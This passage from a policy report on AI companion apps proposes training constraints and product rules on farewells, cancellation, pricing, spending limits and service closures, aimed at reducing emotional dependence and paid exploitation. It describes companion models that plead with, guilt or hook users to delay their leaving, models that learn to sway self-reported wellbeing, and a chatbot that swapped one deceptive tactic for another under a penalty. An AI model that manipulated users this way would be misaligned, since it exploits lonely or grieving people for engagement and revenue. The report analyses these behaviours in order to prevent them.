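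These documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and a companion company can avoid such rules altogether by using a model with public weights.

### Emotional reliance before and after training

OpenAI has published some measurements of its own progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with clinicians to define good and bad replies to people who seemed exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and then trained GPT-5 on those definitions. This attachment is close to what this report means by emotional dependence, and OpenAI distinguishes it from healthy engagement.

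On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader found 97% of the new model's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the version released in August 2025. OpenAI estimated that unacceptable replies fell by about 80% in real use. Clinicians who rated 507 replies found only 42% fewer bad ones than from GPT-4o. The three figures aren't exactly comparable because the comparisons use different older models. Even so, a company that relied only on the automated grader might think it had almost solved the problem.

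The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental-health topics, so some of the remaining "bad" replies are probably matters of opinion. OpenAI measured only what the model wrote, so the results don't show whether users became less dependent or saw more of their friends.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had mentioned 500 million weekly users that April, so this would be about 750,000 people. The share would presumably be much higher on a companion app, and its users would often ask for the behaviour that OpenAI trained its model to avoid.

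This is still the best published evidence that training can reduce replies that encourage dependence. It does not cover pleas a companion makes when a user says goodbye or before a user pays.

### Constraints on training

**Leaving engagement and revenue out of the reward** removes the direct pressure to plead, but engagement can still influence which model a company releases. OpenAI, for example, looks at usage patterns when it tries a new version on a small group of users. If a company trains ten versions without any engagement reward and keeps the one with the best retention, it has still optimised for retention. Engagement and revenue therefore have to be left out of the choice between versions too. Companies could still use these figures to find faults, such as slow replies, provided they don't release a clingier model because it scores better on them.

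A company that insists on rewarding engagement could at least **stop counting messages once the user says goodbye**. In the toy example, both farewells would then score zero for engagement, and other qualities, such as kindness, would decide between them. The model might still learn to raise an intriguing subject just before the user usually logs off, and the change would not remove pleas to stay that the model had picked up from novels.

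To **penalise simulated distress at exit**, the company needs a detector that recognises a plea and subtracts a penalty from its score. The plea in the example scored 0.15 higher than the plain goodnight, so any larger penalty puts the goodnight ahead. But suppose the model also drafts "Wait, I have to tell you something", which 35% of users answer. If the detector only recognises sadness, this curiosity hook now has the highest score. Williams and colleagues saw the same kind of substitution when their chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging travel. The penalty should therefore cover every tactic that delays leaving, and it works best when the model isn't also rewarded for engagement.

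**Rewarding long-term wellbeing** comes closest to what users would want on reflection, but wellbeing is hard to turn into a training signal. A month of conversation contains hundreds of replies, and a wellbeing score at the end gives little indication of which ones helped. Irvine and colleagues found even 30-day retention difficult and expensive to measure, even though the app records it automatically. A model can also learn to influence how people report their own wellbeing.

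Wellbeing is more practical as a test before release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions, a company needs about 1,600 people in each group. Recruiting that many would be easy for an app with millions of users but not for a small developer. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer model increased attachment while wellbeing barely changed. A company that measured only wellbeing would have missed the increase in attachment, so companies should also ask users about failed attempts to cut down on use and time spent with other people.

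A model that behaves well as an assistant may beg users to stay when it plays a jealous lover, so a company should test the customised characters that people use. If simulated users say goodbye to a character 300 times and it never begs them to stay, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate for that kind of user is below about 1%. The simulated users should include someone recently bereaved and someone who has already tried to quit, in case the model treats them differently. Testing four kinds of user would take 1,200 conversations per character, which a company can run automatically. An app with millions of characters could start with the most popular ones.

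The best-supported of these measures is training a model directly on examples of good and bad replies, as OpenAI did for emotional reliance. The case for keeping engagement out of the reward rests mainly on simulations, the GPT-4o episode and reasoning about how optimisation works.

### Keeping the warmth

A companion that answered every goodbye with "Session ended" would pass all these tests, but users would probably dislike it, as some disliked the most reserved model in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by a member of OpenAI's staff, describes a middle course in which the default personality is warm but doesn't seek a bond or imply that it has an inner life.

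OpenAI's sample reply to someone who prefers talking to AI shows how this might sound and why it is hard to score. The model says it is glad the person enjoys their talks and that it wants to add to what other people give them, not replace it. It also says it is available at any time, and it ends by asking why talking to an AI feels easier. INTIMA might count both the statement about availability and the question as encouraging companionship, although a therapist might ask the same question for good reasons.

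A more useful distinction is whose needs the reply is about. "Good luck with the interview tomorrow" is warm and concerns the user's life, while "I'll be lonely until you tell me how it went" gives the user a duty to the character. Trainers could write pairs like this for many situations, with both replies equally affectionate and showing the same memory of the user, and reward the one about the user's life. People who enjoy melodrama could still ask for a character who weeps at goodbyes, as long as the model stops playing the role when they say they need to go to bed.

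## Product rules that separate attachment from payment

Training can make pleas rarer, but no developer can guarantee that a model will never write one. Product rules change the app around the model so that a plea is less likely to lead to a payment. They can also be easier to check. Inspectors can see whether a cancellation page shows the character, but they may disagree about whether a reply was too affectionate. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation called parts of the state's bill vague and asked for testable requirements tied to concrete product features.

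### Leaving and cancelling

*When a user says goodbye, the companion replies once and the chat ends.* This rule targets every tactic that delays leaving, including curiosity hooks. The company would need a small program that recognises goodbyes. The app would then send one friendly line without a question and replace the typing box with a button to restart the chat. The program will make mistakes, since "I have to go through another scan tomorrow" begins like a goodbye, but a user can reopen the chat with one tap.

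In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells kept people in the chat longer than a plain one, and many of those who answered did so politely. After a character grabbed them by the arm, one participant suggested talking again after 8 pm. A chat that has visibly ended spares people the awkwardness of replying. However, the experiment did not test a chat that closes itself, and participants who pressed the exit button were asked whether they were sure.

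A company could evade the rule by moving the plea from the chat to a pop-up or notification. HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever a user closed a chat, according to Rauh and colleagues. One woman interviewed by Chen and Hiniker was visiting her boyfriend's city when her AI companion sent a notification asking why she was "with a person and not me right now". The rule should therefore cover pop-ups and stop the character from sending messages until the user returns, unless the user has asked for them.

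*Users cancel on an account page where the character does not appear or speak.* If a user tells the character they want to cancel, the app shows a link to that page. Four of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe. A company could still wear people down with surveys and discount offers, so the rule should also require that cancelling take no more steps than signing up.

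### Keeping the character out of sales

*The character can't mention prices, paid gifts or renewal, and the system that writes its replies has no access to spending data.* The first rule stops the character from presenting a sales pitch as affection. The second stops it from becoming warmer the day before a plan expires, or towards users who tend to buy when they are sad.

To build this, a company would keep billing records in a separate system. The model would receive a list of the features that are switched on, such as voice, but not their prices or the plan's end date. A filter would catch sales talk in the model's replies, and all offers would appear in a shop, in the company's own words. The model could still sometimes infer who subscribes, because voice may be limited to subscribers and some users will mention their plan.

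An auditor could test whether a character treats users differently based on what they have paid by holding the same conversations from accounts with different payment histories. If the character pleaded in 5% of conversations with one group and 10% with the other, about 435 conversations per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The rule would also make gifts less troubling. A character could be delighted with a scarf, but it would not be told whether the scarf cost $1 or $50, so its gratitude could not rise with the price. It could still ask for flowers in a story if the app supplied them free, as with the sardines in the British regulator's seagull example.

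The evidence for this rule is indirect, because the audit did not measure whether showing Replika's character behind an offer increased sales. Companies could test this by removing the character from half of their offers. If sales and refund requests both fell, the character had probably been leading people to buy things they regretted.

A rule that hides billing data from the model only works if the company also keeps revenue out of training. Otherwise, the model might learn to sound lonely because doing so increases revenue, even without access to anyone's bill.

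### Prices, draws and paywalls

*Every item has a price in real money.* This stops in-app currency from hiding what a gift costs. A shop would list a scarf at $4 instead of 400 gems. A company could still obscure the price by mixing free and paid gems, so the simplest version of the rule is to sell items directly for money. Default settings need a similar rule, because the auditors found an app that selected a paid chat model by default when free ones were available.

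*The app sells no random draws.* Users would buy the card they want at a listed price. The main argument for this rule is the link between loot-box spending and gambling problems. The rule would probably cost companion companies little, since draws can account for only a small part of Talkie's revenue. But many games ignored Belgium's ban on loot boxes, and a company could rename a draw a "mystery gift". The rule should therefore cover any random reward that a user can get more of, or get sooner, by paying.

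*No paywall appears in the middle of an intimate exchange.* This rule would block cases such as Replika's blurred selfie and the companion whose arguments used up a woman's free messages. Applying it literally would require the company to monitor conversations for intimacy, so it is simpler to ban offers inside all chats, show the user's allowance at the start, and let a conversation finish even if the allowance runs out. All five audited apps told users that a feature cost money only after they had tried to use it.

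A company might respond by offering a very small free allowance, or its character might start a quarrel every evening, which would use up free messages faster. Measuring the allowance in days instead of messages would remove the reward for quarrels, because a user with three free evenings a week would use up one evening however much they argued.

### Spending limits

A spending limit stops a user from paying more than a set amount in a month. Gambling companies have offered such limits for years, so there is more evidence about them than about the other rules.

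Few people set a limit voluntarily. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that only 1.31% of almost 50,000 gamblers set a deposit limit. Heavy players who set one reduced their spending more than those who did not, but people who set limits may already have decided to cut down. In another study, messages to Australian gamblers raised the share who set a limit from 0.08% to 0.71%.

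How sites present a spending limit affects the amount people choose. British gambling sites have offered menus of limits of up to £100,000. Removing the preset options led people to choose limits up to 46% lower, according to GambleAware's *Gamblers reduce their online gambling spending limits by almost half* (2021). But in a separate trial reported by GambleAware, only 3.6% of the 23,592 bet365 customers invited to set a limit did so.

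Setting a limit may not change how much people later spend. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) noted in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* that there was no clear evidence that limits stop people from spending more than they planned. Money and Mental Health, a British charity, summarises research in which better design greatly increased the use of safer-gambling tools but did not substantially change later gambling. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* reports that people in Norway who chose higher loss limits in 2021 gambled more heavily in 2023. People may choose limits partly to fit the gambling they already intend to do.

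These results favour a modest limit that applies to everyone by default. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, recommends default limits for all gamblers. A default that is too high protects almost nobody. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) found that only 160 of 47,000 customers of the betting company bwin exceeded the company's deposit limits over two years.

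Users should be able to lower a spending limit immediately but should have to wait a day to raise it. Many gambling sites already work this way, according to *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*. The delay matters because people who set a limit while calm may override it when upset, as *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* points out. A companion user might, for example, try to raise their limit during a quarrel with the character.

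Companies should also offer a complete block on purchases. Reporting on a trial with 6,049 gamblers, the Behavioural Insights Team warned that some people at risk might choose a limit when they would otherwise have chosen a block. Users can evade a limit by opening a second account or moving to another app.

The gambling evidence applies best to random draws and in-app currency, which a user can buy many times in one evening. In a survey across three countries, people with gambling problems spent about $13 a month more on loot boxes than other people did. *The relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming, psychological distress and spending* attributes the difference to a few very heavy spenders. Spending limits are best suited to this pattern.

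The evidence applies poorly to subscriptions. A monthly limit of $100 does nothing for someone who renews a $20 plan out of guilt. Companion users also aren't necessarily addicted. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that the research does not establish a distinct behavioural addiction to robots or chatbots. The reviewers also doubted that these bonds amount to true attachment, though De Freitas argues that they do. A spending limit can be useful whoever is right, because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis.

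### Changes and closures

*The company gives notice before it changes a character, lets users export their memories, and provides refunds and a wind-down period if it closes the service.* This protects users from a sudden loss and stops the company from charging them to relieve a loss it caused. Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five apps reserved the right to change their terms immediately and without notice. They also observed that popular companion apps often shut down.

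The reactions to the changes at Replika and ChatGPT are good evidence that sudden changes hurt people. Companies can also lose customers over them. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. After an update made it distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, and stopped using it. De Freitas lists abrupt updates among the features that designers should remove. There is less evidence that advance notice would help, and in the experiment with imagined updates, the option to restore the old companion only partly reduced expected mourning.

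A company could run the old version beside the new one for 60 days at no extra charge. The export should include the chats, the character's description and the app's stored notes, in a format that other apps can read. It won't fully recreate the character, but even a partial copy would make it easier for attached users to leave. In the earlier pricing example, a user who would lose $120 of value by switching and expected to stay for a year would pay up to $10 a month more than a rival charged. If an export saved half of that value, the user would pay at most $5 a month more.

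If the service closed, someone who had paid $120 for a year and used four months would get $80 back. Companies should hold prepaid fees in a separate account so that the money for refunds is still there if they go bankrupt. The wind-down period would also give people time to say goodbye, as many participants chose to do at the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

A company might avoid giving notice by calling every change a safety fix. Real safety fixes can't wait 60 days, so the rule should allow them without notice but require the company to explain them afterwards and offer refunds. Notice should come from the company rather than the character, because a character announcing its own end is making a very strong plea.

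### Break reminders and "this is an AI" notices

Legislators have relied heavily on notices reminding users that they are talking to software. Washington's law, for example, requires one every three hours, or every hour for minors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The idea is that these reminders will make people less attached.

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper, covered in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls this "dual consciousness", in which users know the chatbot can't care for them but still feel connected to it. In *A Responsive Present, a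 Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could do harm. An isolated person may feel even more alone when told that their one source of support isn't human. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the companion.

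They also suggest that people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could deepen attachment. The evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a small study in which participants disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human, even though they knew it wasn't.

Other researchers are more hopeful. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the researcher Shen says some users don't realise that chatbots aren't real, and the team suggests that reminders within the chat could help. A notice can correct that belief, but it helps users much less if they already know the chatbot isn't real. This favours a clear notice at sign-up and an honest answer whenever a user asks, with no repeated reminders while someone is distressed.

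A simpler problem with break reminders is that people ignore them. *Designing for the Moment* (2026), a study of one-minute wellbeing activities, found that reminders set for two hours later were so easy to ignore that most participants never returned to them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude for about a week, which was too short to show whether people would keep paying attention, and did not establish any change in behaviour. People whom Zhao and colleagues assigned to give up AI assistants for two weeks did become slightly less lonely, but that is a far bigger commitment than taking the break a reminder suggests.

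A character could also deliver the reminder. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompted 20 desk workers to take breaks. The pet looked sad when a user skipped a prompt, and one participant said this made a ten-minute delay "feel like a penalty". Eight complained that prompts came at bad moments. Still, participants on average leaned towards disagreeing that the pet's demands put pressure on them, and they paid somewhat more attention to their health habits. A simulated need can therefore serve the user's own goal. In a companion app, the reminder should come at a natural pause, and postponing it should not change the character's mood.

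### Who pays for the companion

The rules that matter most depend on how a company earns its money.

| Business model | How attachment could bring in money | Most important protection |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Guilt or fear of loss leads users to renew | Cancellation without the character |
| Advertising | Extra visits and minutes show users more ads | A goodbye that ends the chat |
| Public-benefit company | The same ways as at any company with the same products | The rules for whatever it sells |
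| Publicly funded service | No sales, but high usage may help to justify its budget | A wind-down period if funding ends |

A flat subscription with no extras is the easiest commercial model to make safe, because the company earns nothing extra from longer chats and asks for money only at known times. Advertising is the hardest, because the company earns more whenever a character that sounds lonely draws a user back. A publicly funded service would not need to sell anything to users, but many people would hesitate to confide in a companion run by the state, and a new government could close it.

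Flourish, the wellness app that produced no manipulative farewells in the audit, belongs to a public-benefit company, which has a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its character, Sunnie, suggests activities such as complimenting someone. In a six-week trial with 486 students, those with the app became less lonely and reported more positive feelings than those on a waiting list, but the app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Proactive Mental Health*).

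Flourish's legal form doesn't rule out commercial features. The app rewards users with badges and streaks, which count consecutive days of use, and Flourish advertises it as free with in-app purchases. One app can't show whether its company's legal form caused its good record. A better test would compare many public-benefit companies with many ordinary ones that sell similar companions.

The research on Flourish also isn't fully independent. Two of the trial's authors work for Flourish, and Cachia and colleagues disclose that De Freitas, who led the farewell audit, advises the company and holds shares in it. That does not make the audit's count wrong, but a replication by people with no stake in the company would be useful.

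### One renewal, before and after

Suppose that Dana pays $20 a month for a companion called Theo. Her plan renews on Friday, and her mother died two weeks ago.

In an app without these rules, Theo sends a notification on Thursday evening saying he has been worried about her. She tells him about the funeral. He records a voice message to comfort her, but it stays locked until she spends 300 gems, so she buys the smallest bundle, 1,000 gems for $10. Later she writes that money is tight and she should probably cancel. Theo replies that he would be lost without her. On the subscription page, his face appears behind a large button marked "Keep Theo". She renews, partly because cancelling feels like losing someone again. The company has collected $30, and the 700 gems she has left give her a reason to return.

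Under the rules, the company emails Dana a week earlier with the renewal date, the price and a cancellation link, and tells her that the app will keep her chats for 90 days if she leaves. On Thursday she opens the app to talk, and Theo responds as warmly as before. No offer of voice messages interrupts the chat, because her plan either includes them or doesn't. When she mentions cancelling, Theo tells her that it is her decision and that he is sorry the week has been so hard, and the app shows a link to her account page. She says good night, he wishes her some sleep, and the chat ends. The next morning she looks at the price on a page that doesn't show Theo's face.

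Dana may still renew, and the $20 may be well spent. If she cancels, she may miss Theo badly, but her chats will be intact if she returns within 90 days. The rules don't change her attachment to Theo, but they remove the paid interruption, the guilt and the unspent gems from her decision.

### What the rules would cost

Some users would find the service less personal. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who complained to a companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you". Theo could still write poems and give imaginary flowers, but he would send things unprompted only if Dana had chosen that. An app could let users choose unprompted messages at sign-up, such as a morning message.

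Companies would lose revenue, and other customers would bear some of the cost. In the earlier churn example, a company that gave up effective pleas would have to charge everyone $25 a month instead of $20 to earn as much, including people who had always ignored the pleas.

How much revenue a company loses from a spending limit depends on how unevenly its users spend. If 1% of the payers on Talkie and its Chinese version had each spent $250 in nine months, limiting everyone to $100 in that time would have cut the apps' revenue from subscriptions and credit by about 27%. If everyone had spent about the same, the limit would not have reduced revenue. Companies that lose sales may turn to advertising, which would give them a stronger reason to keep people chatting.

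The rules could also be paternalistic towards adults who want a needy character. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* argues that all chatbots should be less human-like, at least by default. That would take away something many adults knowingly choose. An app with a flat fee and no advertising could let adults switch on tearful goodbyes, because it earns nothing when they stay longer.

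Adults should be able to choose a companion that acts jealous or gets tearful at goodbyes, but not to turn off the rules on sales and payment. A jealous character doesn't need access to the user's billing date, and users who want to buy it gifts can still do so in the shop. An adult who chooses tearful goodbyes may later regret it, so turning the setting on should take a day and turning it off should be immediate, as with raising and lowering a gambling limit.
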